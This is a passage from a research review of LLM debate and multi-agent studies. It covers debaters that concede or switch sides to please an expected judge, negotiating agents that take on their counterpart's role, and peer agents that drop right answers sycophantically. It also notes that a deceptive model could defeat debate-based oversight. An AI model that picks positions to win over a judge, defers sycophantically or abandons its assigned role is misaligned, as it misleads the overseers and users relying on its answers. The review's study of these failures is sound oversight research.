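Kenton and colleagues didn't count concessions. They warn that honesty training may hamper the dishonest debater, and say it would be interesting to repeat the study with "helpful-only" models, which have no such training. They analysed 24 transcripts, all from debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Such a sample will rarely contain a concession by the wrong side, because a judge who reads one will usually choose correctly. It does contain debaters who kept arguing for the wrong answer and won. In 11 of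 the 12 failures on a logic task, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opposing case.

They also examined, without running new debates, what happens when the model can choose its side. They asked the model each question directly and treated the debater assigned the answer it gave as the "protagonist", the one that had chosen its side. The protagonist had the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

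In the matching version of consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge did slightly worse when the protagonist was right but was much more likely to notice when it was wrong. This is the clearest benefit of an opponent in the study, and it depends on the opponent defending the correct answer even though the same model, asked directly, would have given the wrong one.

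### Arguing against a stated belief

A model assigned an incorrect answer might have given that answer itself. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore grouped arguments by whether they matched the debater's own stated view. They started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models answered each question five times, in at most 50 words, and were told not to stay neutral. The researchers took each model's most common answer to a question as its prior belief.

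The models then answered paraphrased versions of the questions. Carro and colleagues dropped every question on which any of the four models changed its position, which left 145. They use "belief" to mean a stable answer, and they acknowledge that this is a relatively weak way to measure belief.

Next, they tested whether a model would stick to its belief when it could choose a side and had read a description of a judge likely to disagree. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read about a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but rarely switched without the description. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often when they would face an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy. A debater allowed to pick its side may therefore pick the one it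 expects to win, so its choice is poor evidence of what it believes.

When the debaters took turns, one model chose a side and the other had to take the opposite one, and then they swapped roles. When they wrote simultaneously, each model argued both sides of every question. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and a prompt that banned conceding. Carro and colleagues don't report whether the models always obeyed the ban.

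The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no invented personality and was told to be objective. In the simultaneous debates, o3 had an Elo rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o had −35.3 and Gemini had −88.3. The first two ratings imply that o3 would beat Claude in 64% of debates, and it won 61%. When Carro and colleagues rated each model separately for defending its beliefs and for arguing against them, all four were more persuasive when defending their beliefs. In the turn-taking debates, Claude was almost level with o3 at defending its beliefs, but fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against them. Consultants also won more often when they argued for their own view.

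Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could produce the same pattern. Haiku, the judge, chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, regardless of who was arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Most chat models would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should lie about having extra certifications. If Haiku usually agrees with the debaters, a debater that argues for its own belief is usually also arguing for Haiku's.

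Having each model argue both sides doesn't remove the effect of the judge's bias, because the side the judge favours still wins more often. A better test would use questions on which two models disagree and have both argue the same side before the same judge. If the model that believes that side does better, the judge's preference for the side can't explain the difference.

Carro and colleagues then asked a different judge, GPT-5-chat, to compare the quality of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of the same question. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments *against* the model's belief higher on relevance, clarity and use of evidence, and these arguments also tended to attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt how far it applies to models.

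The two results are compatible. Haiku decided which side was right, while GPT-5-chat rated how well each side had made its case, and a well-argued case for an unpopular position can still lose. A debater may also need more evidence to defend a position that its audience is likely to reject. Either way, these models weren't arguing half-heartedly for the side they disbelieved, since that should have made their arguments for it worse. Moral dilemmas are a mild test, however, because neither side has to defend a wrong calculation or a false medical claim.

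### Newer designs and judges

Some recent prompts make a debater's concession hard to interpret. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend, but also tells it to "adopt valid points, and converge to the best-supported conclusion". A debater that gives up its answer may be following these instructions. This setup could be a sensible way to find errors in a model's response, but it doesn't test whether a judge can resist a debater that keeps defending a wrong answer.

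*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures judges' beliefs before and after the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Debate improved human judges' accuracy, but consultancy didn't help them; their accuracy was 51.25% before it and 48.75% after. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

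This before-and-after comparison controls for the judge's prior knowledge but not for concessions. If a judge starts with the wrong answer and switches after reading that the debater defending it has conceded, the switch would count as a success for debate.

Two other designs don't require one debater to be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge grades each debater's answer separately, so both can be right or both wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the judge marked both as incorrect. Under one judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from AI models, "Alice" wins if her solution is correct and "Bob" wins if it isn't. Nobody assigns Alice a false answer, but if Bob takes part, he has to attack a correct solution whenever she is right.

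### Does reluctance help?

A debater's reluctance to defend falsehoods is arguably an advantage, because concessions from the wrong side help the judge reach the right answer. In the studies by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. If future models keep this trait, it will continue to favour the truth, whatever caused it.

A model that is reluctant to defend false answers can only go by what it believes is false, and it may be wrong. Suppose the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' study had conceded whenever their assigned answer differed from the one the model gave when asked directly. The judge would have chosen the model's own answer every time and been right on 88%, 84% and 71% of the three types of question, the same scores the model achieved without a debate. The judge would have caught none of the model's mistakes,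 because every debater assigned a correct answer that the model had rejected would have conceded.

The other objection is that a model trying to deceive its supervisor may have no such reluctance. Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that their models tended to be honest, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Their consultancy results are concerning because judges became less accurate as the lone advocate became more persuasive. Their debate results are more encouraging, but the best of 32 drafts from a mostly honest model may be much weaker than an argument from a model trained to win by any means.

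Research on persuasion outside debates also gives reason for caution. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations between people and language models, true and false claims were equally persuasive when people weren't confident in their initial answer. False claims did relatively worse only when people were confident in the truth. Judges in scalable oversight are unsure by design, since otherwise they wouldn't need help. Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. However, these conversations had no opponent to rebut the model, so the results apply more to consultancy than to debate.

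Debaters' reluctance to defend a wrong answer does little harm when a user trusts the model and wants a quick answer, though asking the model directly would take less compute. Reluctance matters more when supervising a model that might deceive, because a judge's accuracy against reluctant debaters is weak evidence of its accuracy against determined ones. Researchers could measure the difference by testing the same judge on the same questions, first with debaters from an ordinary chat model and then with debaters from its helpful-only version. If accuracy stayed the same, the judge had not been relying on the debaters' reluctance. If it fell to the level the judge reaches without a debate, reluctance had accounted for the whole benefit of the debate.

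## Buyer and seller agents that take on each other's role

Some models leave their role because they won't defend a false answer, but agents also leave roles that don't conflict with anything they know. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had language models buy from and sell to each other, and some of the buyers began to speak like sellers. No fact contradicts a buyer's role, such as that of a hotel customer, so Dietrich's proposed explanation for TRUST, that evidence overrides the role, can't explain these failures.

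In one conversation, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash was booking a room with a hotel agent running on GPT-4o. The hotel agent offered late checkout for another $20, which brought the price to $160 a night. The customer agent replied that it had saved the offer, told the hotel agent "you'll be getting Room 103", and asked whether there was "anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel agent confirmed the booking without remarking on the role switch.

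### Two agents with private aims

Shekkizhar and colleagues used three commercial settings: hotel booking, car sales and the procurement of industrial supplies. Each agent's prompt gave it a role, told it to maximize its score, and listed private scoring rules. In the printed hotel prompts, the customer wants a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150.

| | Customer's score | Hotel's score |
|---|---|---|
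| Price | +1 for each dollar below $150, −1 for each dollar above | +0.1 for each dollar of profit |
| Bed | −3 for a queen, −6 for a standard bed | +5 for a king, +3 for a queen |
| Extras | +5 for Wi-Fi (−5 without it), +3 each for breakfast and late checkout | +1 for each extra sold |
| Completed booking | no bonus | +10 |

The agents' interests conflict over price, but both can gain from a booking. At $140 with Wi-Fi, for example, the customer scores 15 points and the hotel earns its completion bonus.

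The researchers paired each of 22 versions of the customer, which differed in model and reasoning settings, with each of three sellers: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gave 66 configurations. Including a fourth setting, in which a patient consults a doctor, there were more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had at most 12 turns.

### Detecting the first departure

GPT-4o processed each finished conversation along with a description of both roles. It identified which agent, if either, departed from its role and the first message where this happened. Its instructions listed typical signs, such as a customer saying "We have availability" or welcoming guests. A single out-of-role message was enough to count the whole conversation as echoing.

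People then labelled a sample of conversations, about half of which GPT-4o had flagged for echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues report 91.1% agreement with GPT-4o on 150 conversations, but no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage. All their published figures fit a sample of 90, with 30 from each commercial setting. If the sample was 90, people confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 conversations that GPT-4o had flagged and found it in 2 of the 45 it had not flagged.

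The choice of judge affects the rates considerably. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their rates may be too low. The human labels suggest otherwise. If GPT-4o made the same errors on this sample, the corrected rate would be

$$0.28 \times \frac{39}{45} + 0.72 \times \frac{2}{45} \approx 0.27,$$

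so the other three judges were probably too quick to see echoing. The human reviewers worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o, however, so they would have shared any fault in its definition.

Low measured rates of echoing are less certain than high ones, because the same figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that had no echoing. Those errors hardly matter to a measured rate of 70%, but they could account for half of a measured rate of 9%. False alarms were worse in Luo and Laban's *SPASM*, where the judge, Qwen-max, flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations in which human annotators found no echoing, depending on the pair of models.

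### Which models echoed

Across the commercial settings, individual models took on the other agent's role at average rates of about 5% to 70%. GPT-5 had the lowest average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had high rates in every setting.

| Customer's model | Echoing in the three commercial settings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
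| GPT-4o | 17% in procurement, 25% in hotels, 58% in car sales |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |

Echoing rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also varied, by about 43 percentage points between each model's best and worst settings. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between companies, so a single rate for "Claude" or "Gemini" would be misleading. Model size doesn't explain the ranking either, since the smaller Llama model echoed less than several much larger models.

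The models ranked differently again in the medical setting. Most never echoed, but GPT-5 did in 2% of conversations, the Gemini models in 15% to 18%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%. After hearing its doctor's advice, one patient agent began to interpret its own test results and told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps both agents keep their roles. If so, it is odd that Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did worst as a patient after doing well as a customer.

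### Why customers rather than sellers

Most of the echoing came from customer agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to training. Developers train chat models to serve people, so the models see many examples of an assistant confirming an order and few in which they are the customer. A model playing a customer then falls back into the more familiar assistant role.

This is plausible, but the design favours it, because the researchers deliberately chose sellers that echoed little and varied only the customers. A fair comparison would give the same model both roles. GPT-4o was one of the chosen sellers, yet it echoed in 58% of the car sales in which it was the customer. Judging how much of that difference is due to the role requires knowing how often it echoed when selling cars to comparable customers.

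*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, has each model play both sides. When a deal closed, 12 of the 13 agents secured more of the surplus (the total gain available from a deal) as sellers than as buyers, which fits the training explanation. But the advantage was largest for three agents that opened with especially high prices when selling, including Claude Opus 4.7, and every agent kept the same general bargaining style in both roles. A model can therefore do poorly as a buyer while still keeping to the buyer's role.

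Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer agent's reasoning sometimes shows the mix-up directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a customer whose booking had just gone through, wrote in its reasoning that it had the offer "safely tucked away in my system". It also called the hotel agent "the user", which in ordinary chat means the person the model is supposed to serve.

### Late in the conversation

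Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Gemini 2.5 Flash began a little earlier (6.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro a little later (8.9). GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, they began around the third or fourth turn. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that a model's attention to its instructions weakens as the transcript grows.

The stage of the negotiation could also explain this timing. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so an echo at turn 7.6 comes near the end, when the agents are settling and confirming the deal. A hotel employee's phrases are also most predictable at this point. In another booking, the hotel agent confirmed a reservation with "You're all set, Mr. Smith!" The customer agent, playing Mr. Smith, replied "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said it looked forward to welcoming him to the hotel.

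Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding ten turns of small talk before the first offer. Echoing should then begin earlier in the negotiation if it depends on length, but still begin at the confirmation if it depends on the closing stage. The difference in length between conversations with echoing (9.6 turns) and those without (8.7 turns) is weak evidence that length is the cause, because longer conversations also have more messages in which an echo can occur.

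Luo and Laban measured gradual change separately from echoing. In *SPASM*, a client with an invented personality talks to another agent about a problem such as debt or anxiety. The researchers asked the client the same questions before the conversation and at intervals during it, for instance what motivates it at this stage of life. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and calculated

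$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\,E(A_t)\big),$$

where $A_0$ is the answer before the conversation, $A_t$ the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer has a drift of 0. Drift accumulated over the turns, which supports the idea that long conversations weaken a role, at least in a setting without a deal to close. But a client whose motivation has shifted slightly is still a client. This measure tracks something milder than a customer who thinks it runs the hotel.

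### More reasoning barely helped

Echoing, in which an agent speaks for the wrong side, occurred in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and 32.8% with it. The rate was nearly the same at low (32.7%), medium (32.8%) and high (32.9%) reasoning effort. These averages combine models as different as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are a poor guide to any one model, but comparisons within the same model also showed that reasoning didn't solve the problem.

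Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the models rarely checked in their reasoning whether the next message suited their role. Mentioning the role did not guarantee that a model would keep to it. OpenAI's o3, at high effort, wrote in its reasoning that "as a customer agent" it wanted the conversation to feel natural and needed to ask for quotes. Yet an o3 customer at that setting produced the sales proposal mentioned earlier, with unit prices and delivery terms for 100,000 battery cells.

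The seller's part in that conversation may matter as much as the customer's reasoning. Just before o3, the customer, made its proposal, the sales agent had replied that its catalogue had no details for the cells. The deal couldn't go ahead without an offer, and o3 made one. More reasoning about how to complete the task could even encourage this kind of failure, because the quickest way to complete it was to do the other agent's job.

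### Clearer prompts and reminders

The customer agent's prompt came in three versions. The minimal one read "You are a customer agent", the second added that the agent needs accommodation and is looking for good value, and the third explicitly limited the role to representing the customer's interests, with no responsibility for the hotel's business success. Some models improved modestly with the clearer versions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three.

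Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that echoing isn't just a result of poorly specified roles, but their prompts leave some room for doubt. "Customer agent" sounds much like "customer service agent", and the instructions shared by all three versions give the customer "flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and a commission, which would be normal for a hotel employee. The third version also says the agent is booking the room for itself, while the shared text says it is acting on behalf of a human. A prompt without these contradictions might have worked better, though GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 handled these prompts well enough.

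The researchers also tried reminding agents of their roles during the conversation, but this made matters worse. Every few turns, the software added a line such as "You are a customer agent" to the end of the agent's own most recent message. The customer began to copy the reminder into its replies. One reply offered the hotel further help with "your upcoming visit" and, immediately below, stated that its writer was a customer. Because the reminder followed a message in which the agent had already echoed the hotel, the transcript now contained hotel language labeled as a customer's.

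### Stating the role before each message

The remedy that worked best was to have the agent state its role before it replies. Instead of free text, the agent writes a short description of who it is in a `role` field, then its reply in a `message` field. Each word a language model writes influences the ones that follow, so the customer agent has to write that it is a customer immediately before it speaks. The software then removes the `role` field and passes only the message to the other agent, which keeps the conversation natural.

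With this form, echoing fell to 9% in the commercial settings. The test covered 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet customers but left out the Gemini models, which couldn't produce the form while also using the booking tools, so the 9% isn't comparable with the overall rates of 32.8% and 37.7%. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had little room to improve, so most of the gain must have come from the other models. Some of the gain may also have come from the more formal layout rather than the role statement. A form with an irrelevant first field, such as the date, would show how much the layout alone contributes.

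*SPASM* suggests changing how the software presents the conversation history instead. Chat models learn from transcripts that label each message as the user's or the assistant's, and the model's own messages are the assistant's. If two agents in a conversation receive the same labelled transcript, one of them receives its own messages labelled as the user's and its partner's labelled as the assistant's. The natural continuation for that agent is to write as its partner.

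Luo and Laban therefore record who sent each message and, before an agent replies, label its own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner". They tested the nine possible pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With the ordinary transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, with the highest rates when GPT-4o-mini played the client. After relabelling, they found none. (The paper is inconsistent about which relabelled conversations people checked. The main text says all of them, but a table caption says only those flagged by Qwen-max.) Relabelling reduced the gradual drift in personality on most measures, but didn't eliminate it.

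A software error probably doesn't explain the echoing by Shekkizhar and colleagues' customer agents. The code for their failed reminder looks for the agent's own last message under the assistant's label, which suggests that each agent's history was already labeled correctly. The correct label may itself contribute to echoing, because it puts the customer in the assistant's position, opposite a hotel labeled as the "user". Bargaining may also demand more of the role than a chat in which one agent has a problem and the other listens. Checking the labels takes little effort, so anyone building such a system should do that first and then measure whether echoing remains.

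### Deals that look successful

About 93% of the conversations ended with the task complete, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in these. Their published rates therefore don't cover conversations in which confusion over roles may have prevented a deal. To complete a booking, the hotel agent must record a room and a price. The software doesn't check whether the customer agent was still acting as a customer when it agreed, so an operator who tracked only bookings would think the system almost always worked.

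Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that echoing can leave one side with worse terms. They found that outcome quality varied substantially even with the same models and settings, but variation alone doesn't show that echoing was responsible. Their own examples conflict on whether echoing leads to worse terms. The table applies the printed scoring rules to three hotel bookings, assuming each customer had the same preferences and $150 limit.

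| Customer | What happened | Agreed terms | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | echoed before the booking | $160, Wi-Fi, late checkout | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | echoed after the booking | $140, Wi-Fi, breakfast, late checkout | +21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | kept its role | $175, Wi-Fi, breakfast | −17 |

If no booking scores 0, the first customer would have done better to walk away. The second, Mr. Smith, began to speak as the hotel only after he had secured a good deal. The third customer, in the paper's example of successful role-keeping, got the worst terms of all. In a car sale, echoing seems to have saved the customer $1,000. The seller had offered a Toyota for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, now speaking as the dealership, said it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller called this a great deal.

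The researchers chose these four conversations to illustrate behaviour, not prices. Measuring how much echoing harms scores would require comparing scores with and without it within each configuration, counting only echoes that began before the agents settled the terms. A customer that mistakenly gives the seller a discount is no more reliable than one that overpays, but the two errors should be counted as different harms.

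High completion rates can hide losses even when agents keep their roles. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and sellers bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement in 98.4% of cases when the buyer made the first offer and 99.4% when the seller did. They took about three rounds, whereas ideally rational agents would have needed one or one and a half. They achieved about 95% of the possible joint gain before losses from this delay were counted, but only about 66% afterward.

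### From bargaining to debate

A debate's verdict can likewise hide the fact that a debater dropped its role, but these experiments differ from debate in ways that limit how far their echoing rates apply to it. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe their agents' aims as potentially misaligned, not as adversarial, and both sides usually gained by being accommodating. Two debaters who must win over a judge have no deal to close and no reason to help each other, which may make echoing less likely.

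Many debates are also short. Those run by Du and colleagues and Khan and colleagues lasted two or three rounds, ending well before the turn at which most customers began to echo. The risk should be greater in long debates and in roles defined by a relationship rather than a claim. For example, a cross-examiner might start answering its own questions as the witness.

The role field would be easy to try in a debate, and the result would help identify why an advocate fails. Writing "I am the charitable advocate" before each assessment should help a model that has lost track of its role over a long exchange, but it gives the model no new reason to defend a statement it treats as false. If Dietrich added such a field to TRUST and Claude still turned against every statement it scored −1 for factual quality, forgetting the role would be an unlikely explanation.

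## Debaters that give way to their peers

A debater that keeps track of its role can still give way because another agent disagrees with it. Unlike an echoing customer agent, it keeps its identity and changes only its position. Most research on this problem studies peers, which should change their answers when another agent gives a good reason, so a changed answer is weak evidence of sycophancy.

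### More errors than corrections

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents, using all ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a majority vote on the agents' independent answers with a vote after the debate. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, every group did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Seven groups did worse on MMLU and four on grade-school mathematics, though several of the smaller changes are within the reported error.

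Agents generally switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. One question asked what else a concert hall could be used for. GPT-4o-mini considered the other agents' reasoning and chose "theater", the right answer. In its next reply, it cited the versatility that "Agent 2" had emphasized and switched to "university building". Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models so compliant that they adopt a peer's answer even when it is wrong.

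The counts alone can't show that agents defer to their peers, because accurate agents have more right answers to lose. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and agents change one in ten at random. They will turn 8 right answers wrong and at most 2 wrong answers right, without deferring to anyone. Weak agents can lose accuracy in the same way. Three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. They may have copied one another's errors, or the longer prompts may have made their answers more erratic. Wynn and colleagues didn't test whether agents also lost accuracy when they reconsidered without seeing other answers, so their results fit both explanations.

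### Collapse, abandonment and sycophancy

Yao and colleagues tried to measure the deference itself. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each debate used Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or both as debaters, and in some debates a Qwen judge chose the final answer.

Their *disagreement collapse rate* applies only to debates that begin with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right:

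$$\text{collapse rate} = \frac{\text{such debates that do not end with every agent right}}{\text{all such debates}}.$$

They describe the *negative agreement rate* as how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. The formula they print is about the whole group, however:

$$\text{negative agreement rate} = \frac{\text{such disagreements after which no agent is right in the next round}}{\text{all such disagreements}}.$$

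GPT-5-mini rates an agent's replies from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (a pure echo of another agent). The *sycophancy score* is the average of these ratings over the rounds and the other agents.

In a hypothetical set of ten debates, Agent A starts out right and Agent B wrong, and each agent revises once. Both are then right in two debates and both wrong in four, while in the other four A is still right and B still wrong. The collapse rate is 80% and the negative agreement rate is 40%. If GPT-5-mini rates A's reply at 90 in the four debates where A gave way and at 15 in the other six, A's sycophancy score is 45.

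The collapse rate is twice the negative agreement rate because it includes the four debates in which A held out. Counting those debates makes sense if the group has to settle on one answer, but it makes the collapse rate a poor measure of sycophancy. An adversarial debate in which the advocate and the critic both keep their roles to the end would count as a collapse, however well they argued.

The negative agreement rate avoids this problem but misses some agents that give way. If two of three agents are correct and one of them gives way, the rate doesn't change, because the group still has a correct agent. Two agents that write at the same time can also swap answers, and the formula would count this as continued disagreement.

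### High collapse rates and small losses

The table gives the CommonsenseQA results for single-model groups and the mixed pair. For comparison, a single Qwen agent scored 85.50% and a single Llama agent 85.01%.

| Debaters | Accuracy, no judge | Collapse, no judge | Accuracy, judge | Collapse, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 83.62% | 81.71% | 86.65% | 41.27% |
| Two Llama | 83.70% | 86.36% | 85.25% | 41.18% |
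| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 80.41% | 86.49% | 35.51% |
| Three Qwen | 85.59% | 43.36% | 86.08% | 50.00% |
| Three Llama | 84.52% | 49.35% | 85.42% | 38.89% |

The two Llama agents had the highest collapse rate, 86.36%, but their accuracy was only 1.3 points below that of a single Llama agent. Two copies of one model usually give the same answer, so few of their debates start with a disagreement. Yao and colleagues don't report the number of debates behind the rate, which fits 19 of 22, 38 of 44 or a larger multiple. They also don't explain how they scored two-agent debates that ended in a tie, which a majority vote can't settle.

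Without a judge, groups of three collapsed far less often than pairs. Yao and colleagues infer that larger groups resist sycophancy better, but the starting positions may explain the difference. A pair always starts one against one, while a group of three may start with two right agents and one wrong one. If that group simply follows its majority, every agent will end up right.

Adding a judge also cut the pairs' collapse rates by about half. Part of the drop follows from the definition, because the judge has to choose one agent's answer, so no debate can end in disagreement. A judge that chose at random between one right answer and one wrong one would have a collapse rate of 50%. The Qwen judge's rates for the pairs, 36% to 41%, are only moderately lower.

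Across the CommonsenseQA settings, the sycophancy score correlated strongly with the negative agreement rate (0.902). Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to abandon right answers through superficial agreement. But the two measures overlap by design, since GPT-5-mini, which rates sycophancy, is instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that leaves a right answer to join a wrong peer is therefore likely to get a high rating unless it explains the change well.

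A correlation between sycophancy scores and corrections would be more informative. If agents with high scores also adopted more right answers from their peers, the score would be measuring how readily agents change their minds, for good or bad reasons. Yao and colleagues report neither this correlation nor any comparison of GPT-5-mini's ratings with human ones. They found that sycophancy scores rose in later rounds, and they recommend stopping debates after two or three rounds.

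### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao and colleagues then tried to control sycophancy with eight system prompts. They call level 1 a "troublemaker", but its prompt only tells the agent to prioritize accuracy and honesty "even if it means disagreeing". It doesn't tell the agent to oppose anyone. The prompt for level 8, the "peacemaker", tells the agent that it is sycophantic and should please the other agents, even at the expense of accuracy. The scale therefore runs from an honest peer to a flatterer and includes no role like a devil's advocate.

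They tested 45 combinations of these prompts on two Qwen agents, counting no level prompt as an option. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged from 81.98%, when both agents were peacemakers, to 83.87%. The best combination beat the uncontrolled pair by 0.25 points but was 1.63 points below a single agent. These percentages are consistent with the CommonsenseQA validation set, which has 1,221 questions, so 0.25 points is three questions. The best of so many combinations could easily gain that many by chance.

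Accuracy varied more for the mixed pair of Qwen and Llama, from 78.95% to 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without control. The pair's best role combinations were more than three points below Qwen alone. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, which produced the best result for a group of one Llama and two Qwen agents. But the mixed pair was most accurate when both agents were troublemakers.

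Yao and colleagues report no check that agents behaved as their assigned level required, though they could have compared the agents' sycophancy scores at level 1 with those at level 8. Without that comparison, a small change in accuracy could mean either that sycophancy matters little to accuracy or that the prompts barely changed how sycophantic the agents were. A model trained to answer questions correctly might well keep trying to do so when told to flatter. The low accuracy of two peacemakers suggests that the extreme prompt had some effect, but we can infer little from it about the levels in between.

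The same doubt applies to the judge. Accuracy changed little when its level was varied, staying at around 86% to 87% for some CommonsenseQA groups, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the choice of level hardly matters. But when two debaters disagree, the judge must choose one of their answers, and an instruction to please both gives it no clear reason to favour either.

### Asking again without peers

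*Not All Flips Are Conformity* includes a no-peer control, which *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* both lack. When its five GPT-4o agents disagreed on an MMLU-Pro question, they changed 36.98% of their answers after reconsidering without seeing their peers' responses, 46.85% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.56% after also seeing the reasoning.

These figures cover only the 1,040 of 4,900 questions on which the agents disagreed at the start, so they don't apply to ordinary questions. The wording of the instruction also affects the results. On all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, agents changed 16.7% of their answers when told to "reconsider" but 8.8% when told to answer again. A control must therefore use the same instruction as the debate, and the three main conditions all used the same one.

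On MMLU-Pro, 3,277 answers stayed the same when the agent reconsidered alone. After seeing only their peers' answers, agents replaced 960 of these (29.30%) with an answer that a peer had given. They corrected an error in 349 cases, made a new error in 295 and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 316. The rate at which agents adopt a peer's answer is therefore not enough by itself to tell whether they were too agreeable.

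The agents also had unequal opportunities to improve and to get worse. Of the 1,811 wrong stable answers, 891 came from agents with no right peer to copy. Where at least one peer was right, agents corrected 349 of 920 wrong answers (38%). They abandoned 295 of 1,466 right answers (20%). The rates differ partly because agents with right answers more often had peers who agreed with them. After the researchers adjusted for that support, the rates were 33% and 24%. GPT-4o was therefore more likely to switch to a right answer than to abandon one, even though it saw no arguments.

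The adjusted rates may still include some random changes. An agent that keeps its answer in one solitary call might change it in the next, and that change would be counted as peer influence. A second solitary call for each stable answer would measure how often this happens.

These results seem to contradict the finding by Wynn and colleagues that errors outnumber corrections, but the two studies counted changes on different sets of questions. In the GPT-4o study, only 37% of the initial answers on the disputed questions were right, so agents had more wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose. Wynn and colleagues counted changes on all questions, including easy ones that most agents had already answered correctly, and used less capable models.

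Reading one another's reasoning made no net difference to the accuracy of the agents' majority vote. Across 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time, both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read their peers' reasoning. The reasoning led the group to the right answer on 107 questions and to a wrong answer on another 107, and sharing it used 57% more tokens. The experiment had only one round and identical models, so longer or more varied debates might do better.

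### Rankings based on changed answers

The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test, they put GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus under identical pressure. After answering the question correctly, each model saw three anonymous peers support the same wrong answer and one support the right one. The adoption rates for DeepSeek and Qwen in the table are calculated from the published counts.

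| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 36.98% | 11.91% | 74.07% |
| Changed after seeing peers' answers | 46.85% | not reported | 47.83% |
| Stable answers replaced with a peer's | 29.3% | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| Right answers abandoned under identical pressure | 5.05% | not tested | 2.91% |

GPT-4o and Qwen are almost level in the second row. But GPT-4o changed its answer more often with peers than without them, while Qwen changed its answer far less often with them. The researchers suggest that seeing other answers may have made Qwen's otherwise erratic answers more consistent. Qwen deferred more often than GPT-4o among stable answers, but less often under identical pressure. A buyer who wants a debater that stands firm could justify choosing either model, depending on which row they use.

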